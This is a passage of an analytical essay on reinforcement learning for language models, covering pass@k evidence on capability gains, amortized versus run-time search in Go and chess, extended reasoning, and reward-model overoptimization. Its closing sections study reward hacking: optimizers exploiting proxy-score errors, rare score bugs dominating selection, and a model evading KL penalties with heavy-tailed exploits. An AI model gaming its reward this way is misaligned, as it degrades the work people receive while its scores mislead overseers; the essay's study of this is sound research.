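| Training steps | Training problems, k = 1 | Training problems, k = 256 | New problems, k = 1 | New problems, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
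| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The base model could already solve about two-thirds of the problems given enough attempts. Training made the model much more likely to succeed on a single attempt but slightly reduced the number of problems it could solve at all. On the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME, a base model solved 23 at least once, and its trained counterpart solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a subset of about 50 coding problems, a trained model solved one that its starting model had missed but failed four that the starting model had solved.

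Lucky guesses could inflate these results. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind rare successes. In a set of school-level problems, the base model solved 25 less than 5% of the time, and it produced at least one sound solution for 24 of them. Coding showed the same pattern, and code is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

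In tests by Yue and colleagues, reinforcement learning seems to have added almost nothing to the range of problems the model could solve. They compared six training algorithms. At 256 attempts on new problems, three matched or slightly beat the base model, scoring 69.2% to 69.7%, and three fell slightly short. On an easier benchmark, all six came out slightly ahead. These figures don't support the paper's stronger conclusion that reinforcement learning narrows what a model can do.

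The narrowing in the later steps may also come from repetition. With 128 problems per step, the model went through its 2,000 training problems about 29 times in 450 steps, whereas R1-Zero went through its problems 1.6 times. After step 150, the model gained another 16 points on its training problems but only 3 on new ones.

When Yue and colleagues trained a model with a small penalty for diverging from the base model, accuracy on a single attempt stayed about the same, but coverage at 128 attempts was much lower than without the penalty. They tried only one strength of penalty, so the result may not hold for other strengths, but it shows that developers can't assume that keeping a model closer to its base distribution will preserve rare solutions.

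### Does one success in 256 count as a capability?

Yue and colleagues count a problem as within a model's reach if the model ever solves it. They acknowledge that this definition fails for extremely large numbers of attempts, since random typing would eventually produce every proof. Harding and Sharadin define a capable model as one that succeeds reliably when it tries, which leads to nearly the opposite conclusion. By their definition, a model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts isn't capable of solving it, and training that makes it succeed reliably creates a capability.

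The practical difference depends on whether someone can recognize the right answer. A programmer with good tests can run a base model 256 times and keep the version that works, but a patient who asks a medical question that many times gets conflicting answers and can't tell which is right, so nearly all of the value for the patient is in reliability.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that short training runs mostly taught a model to present its answers in the expected format, which accounts for part of the gain in reliability. The same study examined 29 school-level problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. But when training continued for 2,000 more steps beyond an apparent plateau, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% even under a lenient grading rule, which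 suggests a real but modest gain in reasoning.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a report by practitioners, calls its result "decisive" evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't expand what a model can do. But its test had only 30 problems, and the drop it measured at 64 attempts, from 66.7% to 63.3%, is a difference of one problem.

### Longer training and harder problems

The best-known reply to Yue and colleagues is *ProRL* (2025) by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, whose full title claims that prolonged reinforcement learning "expands reasoning boundaries". According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), *ProRL* presents evidence of behaviour that the base model didn't produce even under extensive sampling, and Yuan and colleagues (2025) present similar evidence from controlled tasks that require a model to combine skills it already has. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026),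 a survey, reports that models found new strategies when developers trained them for long enough and periodically replaced the reference model with a recent snapshot, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero.

R1-Zero's training run involved about 5.3 million attempts, more than ten times as many as the longest run in the table above. Yue and colleagues left open whether models trained in much larger runs would overtake the base model.

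But training length isn't the whole explanation, since short runs can also widen coverage. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics for only 200 steps. On most mathematics tests, training had the familiar effect of improving single attempts and lowering coverage at 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a puzzle task that the base model rarely solved, success rose from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. Adding coding problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change on a coding benchmark.

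Cheng and colleagues explain the mixed results with a simple model in which a system picks a strategy from a fixed list and then carries it out. They prove that training can widen or narrow coverage just by changing how often the system picks each strategy. Suppose a puzzle requires a strategy that the base model picks once in 10,000 attempts. The base model will solve the puzzle in 1,024 attempts about 10% of the time. If training on other problems raises the rate to one in 100, 1,024 attempts will almost always be enough. This would look like a new ability, although the list of strategies hadn't changed. Because the proof assumes a fixed list, it can't show that reinforcement learning never invents a strategy.

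In a direct search for new strategies, the same study found that 12.7% of the trained model's answers used an approach that didn't appear among the base model's 16 answers to the same question. This is weak evidence of invention, because an approach that the base model uses once in 50 attempts would be missing from 16 answers 72% of the time. According to *Primitives and Paths* (2026), success rates over many attempts are an imperfect measure of what a base model can do. A base model's pretraining text may also already contain the behaviour in question.

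Chess allows a closer look because researchers can calculate the probability a model assigns to every legal move. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and then rewarded them only for solving a puzzle without a mistake. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes promoted a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three. It also strengthened wrong moves that the model already favoured, and both effects became more common as the puzzles got harder.

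This helps explain why the chess models kept improving on single attempts while the larger ones barely changed at 16 attempts. But the model could already play a move with a probability of just under 5%, and would do so at least once in 64 attempts about 96% of the time. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can make good but rarely played moves more likely, not that it can add moves that were out of the model's reach.

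### Returns to more reinforcement learning

Developers who consider easing off also need to know how quickly the benefits shrink. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), by Devvrit et al., fits an S-shaped curve to the success rate R after an amount of computation C. Cheng and colleagues write it as

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R₀ is the starting success rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the computation needed to reach half the possible gain, and B controls how steep the curve is. The early part of a run predicted the later part well, including in one run of 100,000 GPU-hours. Some training recipes had higher ceilings than others, but many technical details mainly changed how quickly a model approached its ceiling.

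How much of the gain a developer loses by using less computation depends on how much it has already used, so no single figure can describe the loss. If B is 1, halving the computation from eight times C_mid reduces the gain from 89% to 80% of what is possible, while halving it from C_mid reduces the gain from 50% to 33%.

Far below the ceiling, a simpler rule works about as well: each tenfold increase in computation adds the same number of points. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found this steady improvement in mathematics across Qwen models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and larger models learned more from the same computation. Cheng and colleagues tested both rules by fitting them to 200 training steps and then continuing training to step 350. A model trained only on mathematics kept improving at the steady rate, while one trained on mathematics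 and code began to level off. Predictions were reliable in mathematics but less so for coding and planning.

In their chess experiments, Shen and colleagues found that ranking models by their success at prediction before reinforcement learning gave almost the same order as ranking them by puzzle score afterwards. Models that had seen more games also gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. For the smallest model tested, the best share of computation to use for reinforcement learning grew from 5% to 32% as the total budget increased. Both stages matter, and optimizing for results helps most when a model already knows a lot. The same pattern appeared in a mathematics model with a billion parameters, which is tiny by commercial standards.

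Evidence from frontier models is thinner. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) claims that success rates on the training problems rose steadily with more reinforcement learning, both for single attempts and for 16 attempts. It also claims that accuracy improved on tasks the model hadn't seen. If so, a leading developer's gains from reinforcement learning had not yet leveled off. But the announcement gives no figures, and 16 attempts are too few to show whether the model kept its rarest solutions.

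### Long tasks

Yue and colleagues suggested that reinforcement learning might do more for agents, which act, observe what happens and act again. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* by limiting both the number of attempts and the number of searches an agent could make in each attempt. Some questions required two searches in sequence, such as finding out who directed a film and then looking up the director's nationality. On 100 of these questions, with 64 attempts at each, a base model solved 77 and its trained version solved 81.

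Zhai and colleagues conclude that training "genuinely enlarges" what the agent can do, but the trained agent solved only five questions it had missed before training, and missed one it had solved. If each change were a coin flip, a split at least that uneven would occur 22% of the time. On mathematics problems that weren't part of the training, the agent gained three and lost three, which suggests how much the results vary by chance. They attribute the gain to more frequent use of strategies the base model already had. The evidence that training on results works better than imitation is stronger. A model trained to copy expert solutions to the same questions solved only 73. The agent trained on results solved nine questions that this model missed, and missed one that it solved.

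Writing an operating-system kernel, one of the jobs in *SpecBench*, takes far more steps than two searches. On jobs that long, greater reliability becomes hard to distinguish from new skill. Suppose a job takes 200 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about once in 1.4 billion attempts, so no experiment would ever record a success. If its reliability rises to 99% per step, it will finish 13% of the time. By any practical pass@k test, it has gained a completely new ability, although at each step it is doing what it already did 90% of the time.

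Real agents can often notice and repair mistakes, so their chances of success fall less steeply as tasks get longer. But training on results can strengthen this ability, which is close to the kind of steering past obstacles that Soares thought long projects require. The calculation therefore gives his view some support. However, long tasks also require agents to make fewer mistakes in the first place, and that doesn't take a stronger push towards a goal.

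Long tasks also make reinforcement learning harder to start. If a model almost never finishes the job, all 16 attempts in a group fail and it learns nothing from them. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) demonstrates this on a small scale by training a model to reproduce a film quotation. The base model succeeded about 0.5% of the time, and all-or-nothing rewards failed to teach it the quotation. When the researchers rewarded it for getting closer, measured by the number of edits needed to correct its answer, success rose to nearly 50%. A model can therefore learn from a more informative score when pass-or-fail rewards don't work, although the experiment doesn't show that training can reach beyond the base model, which would probably have produced the quotation within 256 attempts. Developers of long-running agents could also begin with shorter tasks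 and work upwards.

### What less pressure would cost

For short problems with a dependable checker, using less reinforcement learning would mainly mean needing more computing power. The Qwen base model solved 69% of new competition problems when given 256 attempts, while its most heavily trained version solved 28% with one attempt. In that experiment, the base model had the skill without any training on results, which is evidence against the claim that capability requires this kind of optimization. But a developer who relies on 256 attempts and a checker has moved the selection from training to run-time search, where choosing one of 256 attempts applies up to 8 bits of selection to every answer.

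Without a checker, removing reinforcement learning altogether would severely reduce reliability, taking R1-Zero from 77.9% back to 15.6%. Reducing the amount of training could do much less harm. In the Qwen experiment, stopping after a third of the training kept 82% of the improvement on new problems and preserved more of the model's range. The last 300 steps still helped slightly with single attempts, but they weren't worthwhile for anyone who planned to sample many answers.

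The BoxNet result suggests that, without reinforcement learning on results, a model would probably lose some practical skill as well as reliability on problems that the base model rarely solves. The losses could be greatest on long tasks, where small gains at each step determine whether the model finishes the job. The direct evidence is also weakest there, since the agent study above went no further than a handful of searches.

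## Can learned knowledge replace search?

A developer can train a model until it gives a good answer on the first try, instead of sampling many answers from a base model and keeping the best.

Beren Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, gave names to the two approaches. A direct optimizer works out a response to each problem afresh, as a chess program does when it explores a tree of possible moves before every turn. An amortized optimizer studies a large set of problems with their solutions, then maps a new problem directly to an answer. The learning is expensive, but the cost is spread over every later use, as an accountant amortizes the price of a machine. In simplified notation, with x for a problem, y for an answer and L for a loss (a number that is higher for worse answers), a direct optimizer computes

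y* = argmin over y of L(x, y)

again for every x. An amortized optimizer computes

φ* = argmin over φ of the average of L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ; φ))

once, where the xᵢ are training problems, the yᵢ are their known solutions and φ stands for the parameters of a network f. After that it only has to evaluate f.

### Where 40 bits can come from

If a random plan for a task works once in 2^40 tries (about a trillion), a system with no learned knowledge of the task needs 40 bits of selection at run time. If a trained model proposes a working plan once in every 16 attempts, run-time search has to supply only 4 bits. With 64 proposals, the chance that at least one works is 98%, although someone still has to recognize which one.

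The other 36 bits came from training, so the total amount of optimization is the same. Millidge thinks the shift to training still matters for safety, because a direct optimizer with enough computation can arrive at behaviour unlike anything it has done before, while an amortized one tends to stay close to the solutions it learned from. One reader objected that developers who use reinforcement learning spend extra computation on generating more experience. If harmful solutions appear in that experience, the network will learn them too, and removing them from the data could be as hard as preventing a search from finding them.

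The 36 bits also depend on the task. On an unfamiliar task, the same model might do no better than chance, and run-time search would have to supply all 40 bits. Bad habits from training could even make the model do worse than chance. If it proposed the right plan only once in 2^45 attempts, search would have to supply 45 bits, 5 more than if the model guessed at random.

### Go with the search switched off

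Board games are the clearest test, because researchers can turn off a program's search and measure what its network can do alone. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without any human games. Its single network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Monte Carlo tree search then explores possible continuations, favouring moves to which the network gives a high probability or that have turned out well so far. It uses the network to evaluate each new position it reaches. The program usually plays the move it has explored most often.

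Training repeatedly amortized search. The program played itself, using search for every move. DeepMind then adjusted the network so that its output without search came closer to the moves chosen with search, and the improved network guided the next round of searches.

Training can supply more bits than a single search practically could, because it adds them up over many rounds. In a single search, each extra bit doubles the number of tries needed. In an idealized case, each round of search tries 16 options, which contributes 4 bits, and the network absorbs the whole gain before the next round. Ten rounds supply 40 bits in 160 tries, whereas a blind search would need about a trillion. Real training is much less tidy, and gains build up this way only if partial progress earns a better score.

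DeepMind measured the final system in Elo ratings, in which a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. The network alone, playing whichever move it rated highest, reached 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that used search to beat the European champion in 2015. With search, AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program, though the formula is unreliable over so wide a gap. The trained network played very strongly without search, but the program still needed search to reach its full, superhuman strength.

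### A chess player without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, went further and built a chess player that never uses a search tree. The team at Google DeepMind took 10 million human games and had the chess engine Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after each legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. The team then trained a 270-million-parameter transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict the estimates.

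In fast games against people on the website Lichess, the transformer earned a rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level. Memorization can't explain this, because almost every game soon reaches a position that nobody has played before. Against other programs, its rating was only 2,299. To explain the gap, Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games while programs play on, that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and that programs punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

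"Without search" also needs two qualifications. The transformer scores every legal move, usually about 30, and plays the best, which is nearly 5 bits of selection at run time. It also tended to play indecisively in won positions, where many moves looked equally good, so when its top five moves all scored above 99%, the team checked with Stockfish and, if Stockfish agreed, used Stockfish's choice among the five.

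Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament that included two other programs, each with and without search. For play without search, the table shows the result for the better of each program's networks.

| Chess program | Rating without tree search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Transformer trained on Stockfish's estimates | 2,299 | not tested |
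| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per move | not applicable | 2,711 |

Search added between 440 and 480 Elo points to AlphaZero and Leela, enough for each program to score about 93% against its own network playing without search. The transformer finished 412 points behind the version of Stockfish used to train it.

The transformer compares more favourably on chess puzzles. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, while AlphaZero solved 95.6% with search and at most 82.0% without it. *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) had shown that a better training loss could close most of the remaining gap in this set-up. But AlphaZero's network is a tenth the size of the transformer, so extra capacity may account for some of the transformer's success. In full games, where one mistake in 40 moves can decide the result, AlphaZero with search stayed 171 points ahead.

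Better network design could narrow the gap further. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that the chess-specific networks in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) outplay their own at a similar size and use less computation. But the leading engines still use search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists April 2026 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela, on a different scale from Lichess's.

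A network that copies a teacher inherits the teacher's limits. A perfect copy of Stockfish at 50 milliseconds would play no better than that, whereas Stockfish itself improves with more time. AlphaGo Zero avoided this limit because its search kept finding better moves than the network would choose alone, and the network learned from them. Both networks learned from an enormous amount of search, so neither result shows that a developer could build such a network without using search in training.

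### How much training replaces how much search?

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how far training could replace search in Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models, saved 2,800 snapshots during training, and tested snapshots with different amounts of search on a 9 × 9 board. With each tenfold increase in training computation, a model needed about one-fifteenth of the run-time computation to play equally well, until its search was down to a single position.

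Jones had expected that improving play would take much less computation at run time than in training. His explanation for why it doesn't is that search has to improve play only in the current position, while training has to improve it across every position that might come up.

Whether a developer should put more computation into training or search depends on how often the system will be used. Suppose a developer has used 1,000 units of computation on training, and the system uses 15 units to search for each move. Ten times as much training would take another 9,000 units and cut the search to 1 unit per move, so it would save computation overall after about 640 moves. A company that answers millions of similar questions a day therefore has a strong reason to train more, while a laboratory with one unusual problem has a strong reason to rely on search.

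Jones's figures come from a game small enough for programs to play perfectly, and every model used a 64-position search during training, so the rate of 15 to 10 may not apply elsewhere. The rate is also an average over positions from the game the models had practised, so it is not evidence about an unfamiliar game.

### Look-ahead inside the network

A system may still look ahead with its search tree turned off, because the network may have learned to do so internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for this in Leela's network, which is rated above 2,600 on Lichess without external search. They chose 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version didn't. They counted each player's turn as one move, so the third move is the player's next move after the opponent replies.

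Leela's network keeps separate internal values for each square of the board. The researchers replaced one square's values with those from a slightly altered position and measured how much the network's preference for the right move fell. Replacing the values for the square where the third move would land had an unusually large effect, equivalent to lowering the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13%. They also found a component that carries information from that square back to the square of the first move. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in this component to zero had an effect equivalent to lowering that probability from 50% to about 18% or less. A simple classifier could predict the third move from the network's internal values with 92% accuracy.

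Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of future moves in a chess network, up to a faint trace of the seventh. Cruz also found evidence that the network considers more than one line of play. How much it looked ahead varied greatly with the type of position.

These experiments undermine the claim that a network without a search tree works purely by recognizing patterns, but they don't establish that Leela runs the kind of internal search that Hubinger and colleagues require of an optimizer. Jenner and colleagues deliberately chose hard tactical puzzles, and they don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

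Later work suggests that whatever look-ahead the network does only partly determines the moves it plays. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that Leela would have chosen at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the winning move but the final output was a different one. Look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles, and in 97% of them the network's estimate of the winner favoured the rejected move. Most of the rejected moves were sacrifices, and Leela usually played something quiet instead. A learned preference for safe play, which is sensible in most positions, had overridden the look-ahead. When the researchers pushed the network's internal values away from safe play, it recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions.

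Millidge thought it would be hard to fit a powerful direct optimizer into networks of this kind, because a fixed number of layers leaves little room for repeated search. Some readers thought he was too confident, since nobody knows what a direct optimizer requires. The chess results partly support both views. A network can learn to look several moves ahead within 15 layers, but it can't search for longer when a position is difficult.

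### When language models think for longer

A language model can get around that limit by writing. Each token it produces becomes input for the next pass through the network, so the model can keep computing as long as it keeps writing. Millidge regards this step-by-step reasoning as a basic form of direct optimization. Some of the text is closer to arithmetic or recall than to comparing alternatives, so the length of a model's reasoning is only a rough guide to how much it searches.

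Many developers now let users choose how much a model reasons, so researchers can test the same model with little reasoning and with a lot. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) did this with 1,037 questions from the entrance exam for American law schools. Extended thinking raised GPT-5's accuracy by 3.4 percentage points and Claude Opus 4's by 2.5. Both models were already close to full marks, so GPT-5's gain removed about half of its remaining errors. Claude's whole gain came from logical reasoning, where its accuracy rose by 3.9 points. Its accuracy in reading comprehension changed by 0.2 points, well within chance.

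*GIM* (2026) found a similar pattern across many models. Raising the thinking setting from low to medium helped most with spatial, procedural and quantitative problems, and least with questions that depend on knowledge or retrieving information.

Extra thinking can also help very little even when there is plenty of room to improve. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.5 answered specialist questions about office documents at four depths of thinking, and its accuracy stayed between 59.1% and 59.8%. A more expensive version of the model reached 63.1% but took 6.8 times as long as the lightest setting. In *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), three smaller models predicted how individual people would answer survey questions. Thinking took 3 to 21 times as long and changed their accuracy by no more than 2 points. For two of the models, however, the predictions correlated better with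 the real answers.

Beyond some point, more reasoning can make a model's answers worse. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) increased the reasoning budget of models including s1-32B and R1-32B, and counted how often answers changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Each increase helped less than the one before, and eventually the models lost more right answers than they gained. R1-32B benefited for longer than s1-32B, so the turning point depends on the model as well as the problem.

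*Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) reports the same rise and fall, with models becoming repetitive as their reasoning got longer. It also notes that when a model chooses its own length, long answers are often ones in which it made an early mistake and had trouble recovering, so the mistake may have caused the length. Experiments can avoid this problem by forcing the model to continue, for example by replacing its stop signal with the word "Wait". But a model pushed past its natural stopping point may behave oddly for that reason alone.

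*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) cites studies in which researchers shortened or removed a model's reasoning without making the results worse. These models may have learned during training to give answers directly that they once had to work out in writing, much as AlphaGo Zero's network learned to predict the moves its search would choose. None of these comparisons can show how much of a model's quick answer comes from such amortized reasoning.

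### Familiar and unfamiliar problems

Learned knowledge can replace most run-time search on familiar problems. The remaining search matters mainly where a small advantage decides the outcome, as in top-level chess. Learned knowledge is a weaker substitute for search when the problem is new.

In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a transformer to copy Stockfish's moves, after removing positions that can arise only when a pawn has become another piece. The transformer fully solved 54.7% of puzzles of the excluded type, compared with 58.8% of ordinary ones. The difference was larger in whole games. The transformer finished 214 rating points ahead of a deliberately weakened Stockfish at ordinary chess, but 24 points behind it in Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns.

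Against human and computer opponents on Lichess, however, its Chess960 rating was about the same as its ordinary one. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also depend on familiar patterns and memorized openings, so shuffling the starting position hurts them too. Learned knowledge that transfers imperfectly can still be good enough if competitors have the same weakness.

The transformer came last at Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing every white piece. But ordinary Stockfish couldn't play Horde because it tries to checkmate a king, so the researchers had to use a version with the rules of Horde built in. Search can be applied to a new problem only if someone supplies the rules and a way to recognize success, and outside games that is often the difficult part.

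Millidge draws a stronger conclusion about language models. He argues that asking one for a textbook from the year 2100 can't produce future science, because a model trained to predict today's text will write what people today would guess. This is a fair description of pretraining, but it applies less well to a model that is then trained with reinforcement learning, because that model, like AlphaGo Zero, learns from solutions it found itself.

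The nonprofit ARC Prize runs the ARC-AGI tests, which use tasks designed to be new to the system. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the defining development of the 2025 competition was the refinement loop, in which a system repeatedly improves a program for each task. This is direct optimization, and the best entry still solved only 24% of the hidden tasks.

ARC-AGI-3, a newer test, puts the system in unfamiliar interactive environments where it must adapt as it goes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports one model's scores at six levels of reasoning effort, under two programs that feed it information. The first program carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, while the second preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compresses long histories.

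| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With notes only, higher reasoning effort helped a lot, apart from an unexplained dip at the low setting. The gains shrank at the higher settings, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes as typical. With reasoning preserved, effort made almost no difference. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also reasoned less before each action and scored about three times as high when it could remember more.

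Memory seems to amortize reasoning within a single task here, because the model can reuse what it has already worked out. Much of the reasoning in the notes-only runs probably repeated earlier work. The 96.7% score doesn't show that learned knowledge alone can handle new problems, though, since even at the lowest setting the model was acting, seeing what happened and trying again. Capping the model's reasoning would have lowered its score by 27 points in one set-up and 2 in the other, and in both the model could still have searched by trial and error in the environment.

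## When does optimizing an imperfect objective harder stop helping?

A win at chess or a correct answer to a competition problem is almost exactly what the developer wants, so a system that scores better has nearly always done better work. No score matches what developers want from summaries, legal advice or large programs that closely, so they optimize a proxy. Past some point, the proxy score can keep rising while the work gets worse, and optimizing less would then make the product more useful.

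### A stand-in for human judges

Finding that point requires knowing the true quality of many answers, and human judgements are expensive. Gao and colleagues instead took a reward model, a network that scores answers, with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices, just as commercial reward models are trained to predict human ones. They optimized language models against these smaller proxies, using best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

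As the pressure increased, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base distribution, these formulas fit the gold score R:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how quickly the answers improve at first, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors erode that improvement. Both depend on the proxy. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep improvement.

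If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5, where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. That is a divergence of 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples. The curve returns to zero at d = 5. The table gives gold scores along the whole curve, in standard deviations above the base model's average.

| Samples drawn | KL divergence | Gold score | Share of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 nats | 0.67 | 54% |
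| 64 | 3.17 nats | 1.15 | 92% |
| 1,400 | 6.25 nats | 1.25 | 100% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 nats | 1.16 | 93% |
| 1 million | 12.8 nats | 1.02 | 81% |
| 200 billion | 25 nats | 0 | 0% |

The curve is very flat near its peak. Going from 64 samples to 1,400 takes 22 times as much computation and improves the answers by 9%. Drawing only a quarter as many samples as at the peak would lose about 1.4% of the gain. The decline past the peak is also slow, and nobody will draw 200 billion samples to answer one question.

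Reinforcement learning can go much further, because each training step starts from the model that the previous step produced. Gao and colleagues found that the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. But the fitted curve falls more gently than the one for best-of-n, returning to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak rather than twice. In their runs, reinforcement learning also reached a higher peak than best-of-n, but at a far larger divergence.

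In these experiments, models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both. The larger model didn't seem to find the proxy's weaknesses sooner, though it started from a higher gold score and gained less from the optimization. But Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes, and they warn that neither model was capable enough to manipulate its judge deliberately. The trend may not hold for models that can do so.

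Some developers train directly on people's preferences between answers, without building a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that overoptimization still occurs with this kind of training, and that the formula used for reinforcement learning also fits. The paper used GPT-4 to judge quality.

These results are from older models, and the gold judge was itself a neural network. Real human judges can also prefer an answer that only looks good, which adds a second gap between the score and the goal. Gao and colleagues note that their set-up omits this gap.

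### Why an imperfect score can keep working

A proxy that scores every answer five points too high still ranks them perfectly, so no amount of selection will make the answers worse. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, uses a similar example to explain why optimizing an imperfect proxy harder doesn't always stop helping. The damage depends on whether the proxy's errors affect which answers the optimizer favours.

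Random errors do some harm, but they needn't bend the curve either. Let U be the proxy score, V the true quality and X an independent error, so that U = V + X. If V and X both follow normal distributions with a mean of zero, the expected quality of an answer with score u is

E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

When the two variances are equal, on average exactly half of any gain in the score is a gain in quality, however high the score already is. Selecting from more samples therefore always raises the winner's average quality. For example, increasing the number of samples from 64 to 1,024 raises the winner's average score from 3.3 to 4.6 and its average quality from 1.7 to 2.3, in standard deviations of quality.

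Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall, so independent normal errors can't fully explain their results. They think most of the decline came from answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the proxy may always score longer answers higher, and strong selection will then produce answers far longer than anyone wants.

### Rare errors that are very large

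Now suppose the score is accurate, except that one answer in a million triggers a bug that adds 100 points. Quality is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation one, and answers that trigger the bug are of average quality.

| Samples drawn | Chance that one triggers the bug | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 3.81 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 3.97 |
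| 1 million | 63% | 1.79 |
| 10 million | over 99.99% | 0.00 |

A developer who tested this system with up to 10,000 samples would see steady improvement and have almost no warning of the collapse. At 10 million samples, the system selects only for triggering the bug, so the answer it picks is no better than a random one.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version of this result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. A normal distribution is light-tailed, so its extreme values are very rare. When a score is the sum of a light-tailed quality and a heavy-tailed error, nearly all of an extremely high score almost certainly comes from the error. Under some further conditions, the expected quality of answers that score above a threshold falls back to the average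 for all answers as the threshold rises. If the error is instead independent of quality and has a sufficiently light tail, and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without limit.

Developers often try to prevent overoptimization by penalizing a model for diverging from its base distribution. Kwa and colleagues proved that this can fail completely when the error in the score is heavy-tailed. For example, if the base model's answers score above 1,000 once in a billion attempts, a trained model could raise its average score by about 10 points by producing such answers 1% of the time and otherwise behaving as before. Its divergence would be only 0.15 nats, less than the 0.19 nats from choosing the better of two samples. If the base model's answers score above a million once in 10^18 attempts, the trained model could gain the same 10 points by producing one such answer in every 100,000,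 and its divergence would be 0.0003 nats. By contrast, raising the average of a normal distribution by 10 standard deviations takes at least 50 nats.

A firm cap on the divergence may not help much more. Kwa and colleagues imagine a model that can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits the score, and how extreme each exploit is. Once exploits supply most of the score, the model can make them more extreme and stay under the cap by letting its ordinary answers get worse. Reducing the number of exploits would lower its score much more. They present this outcome as likely but don't prove it.

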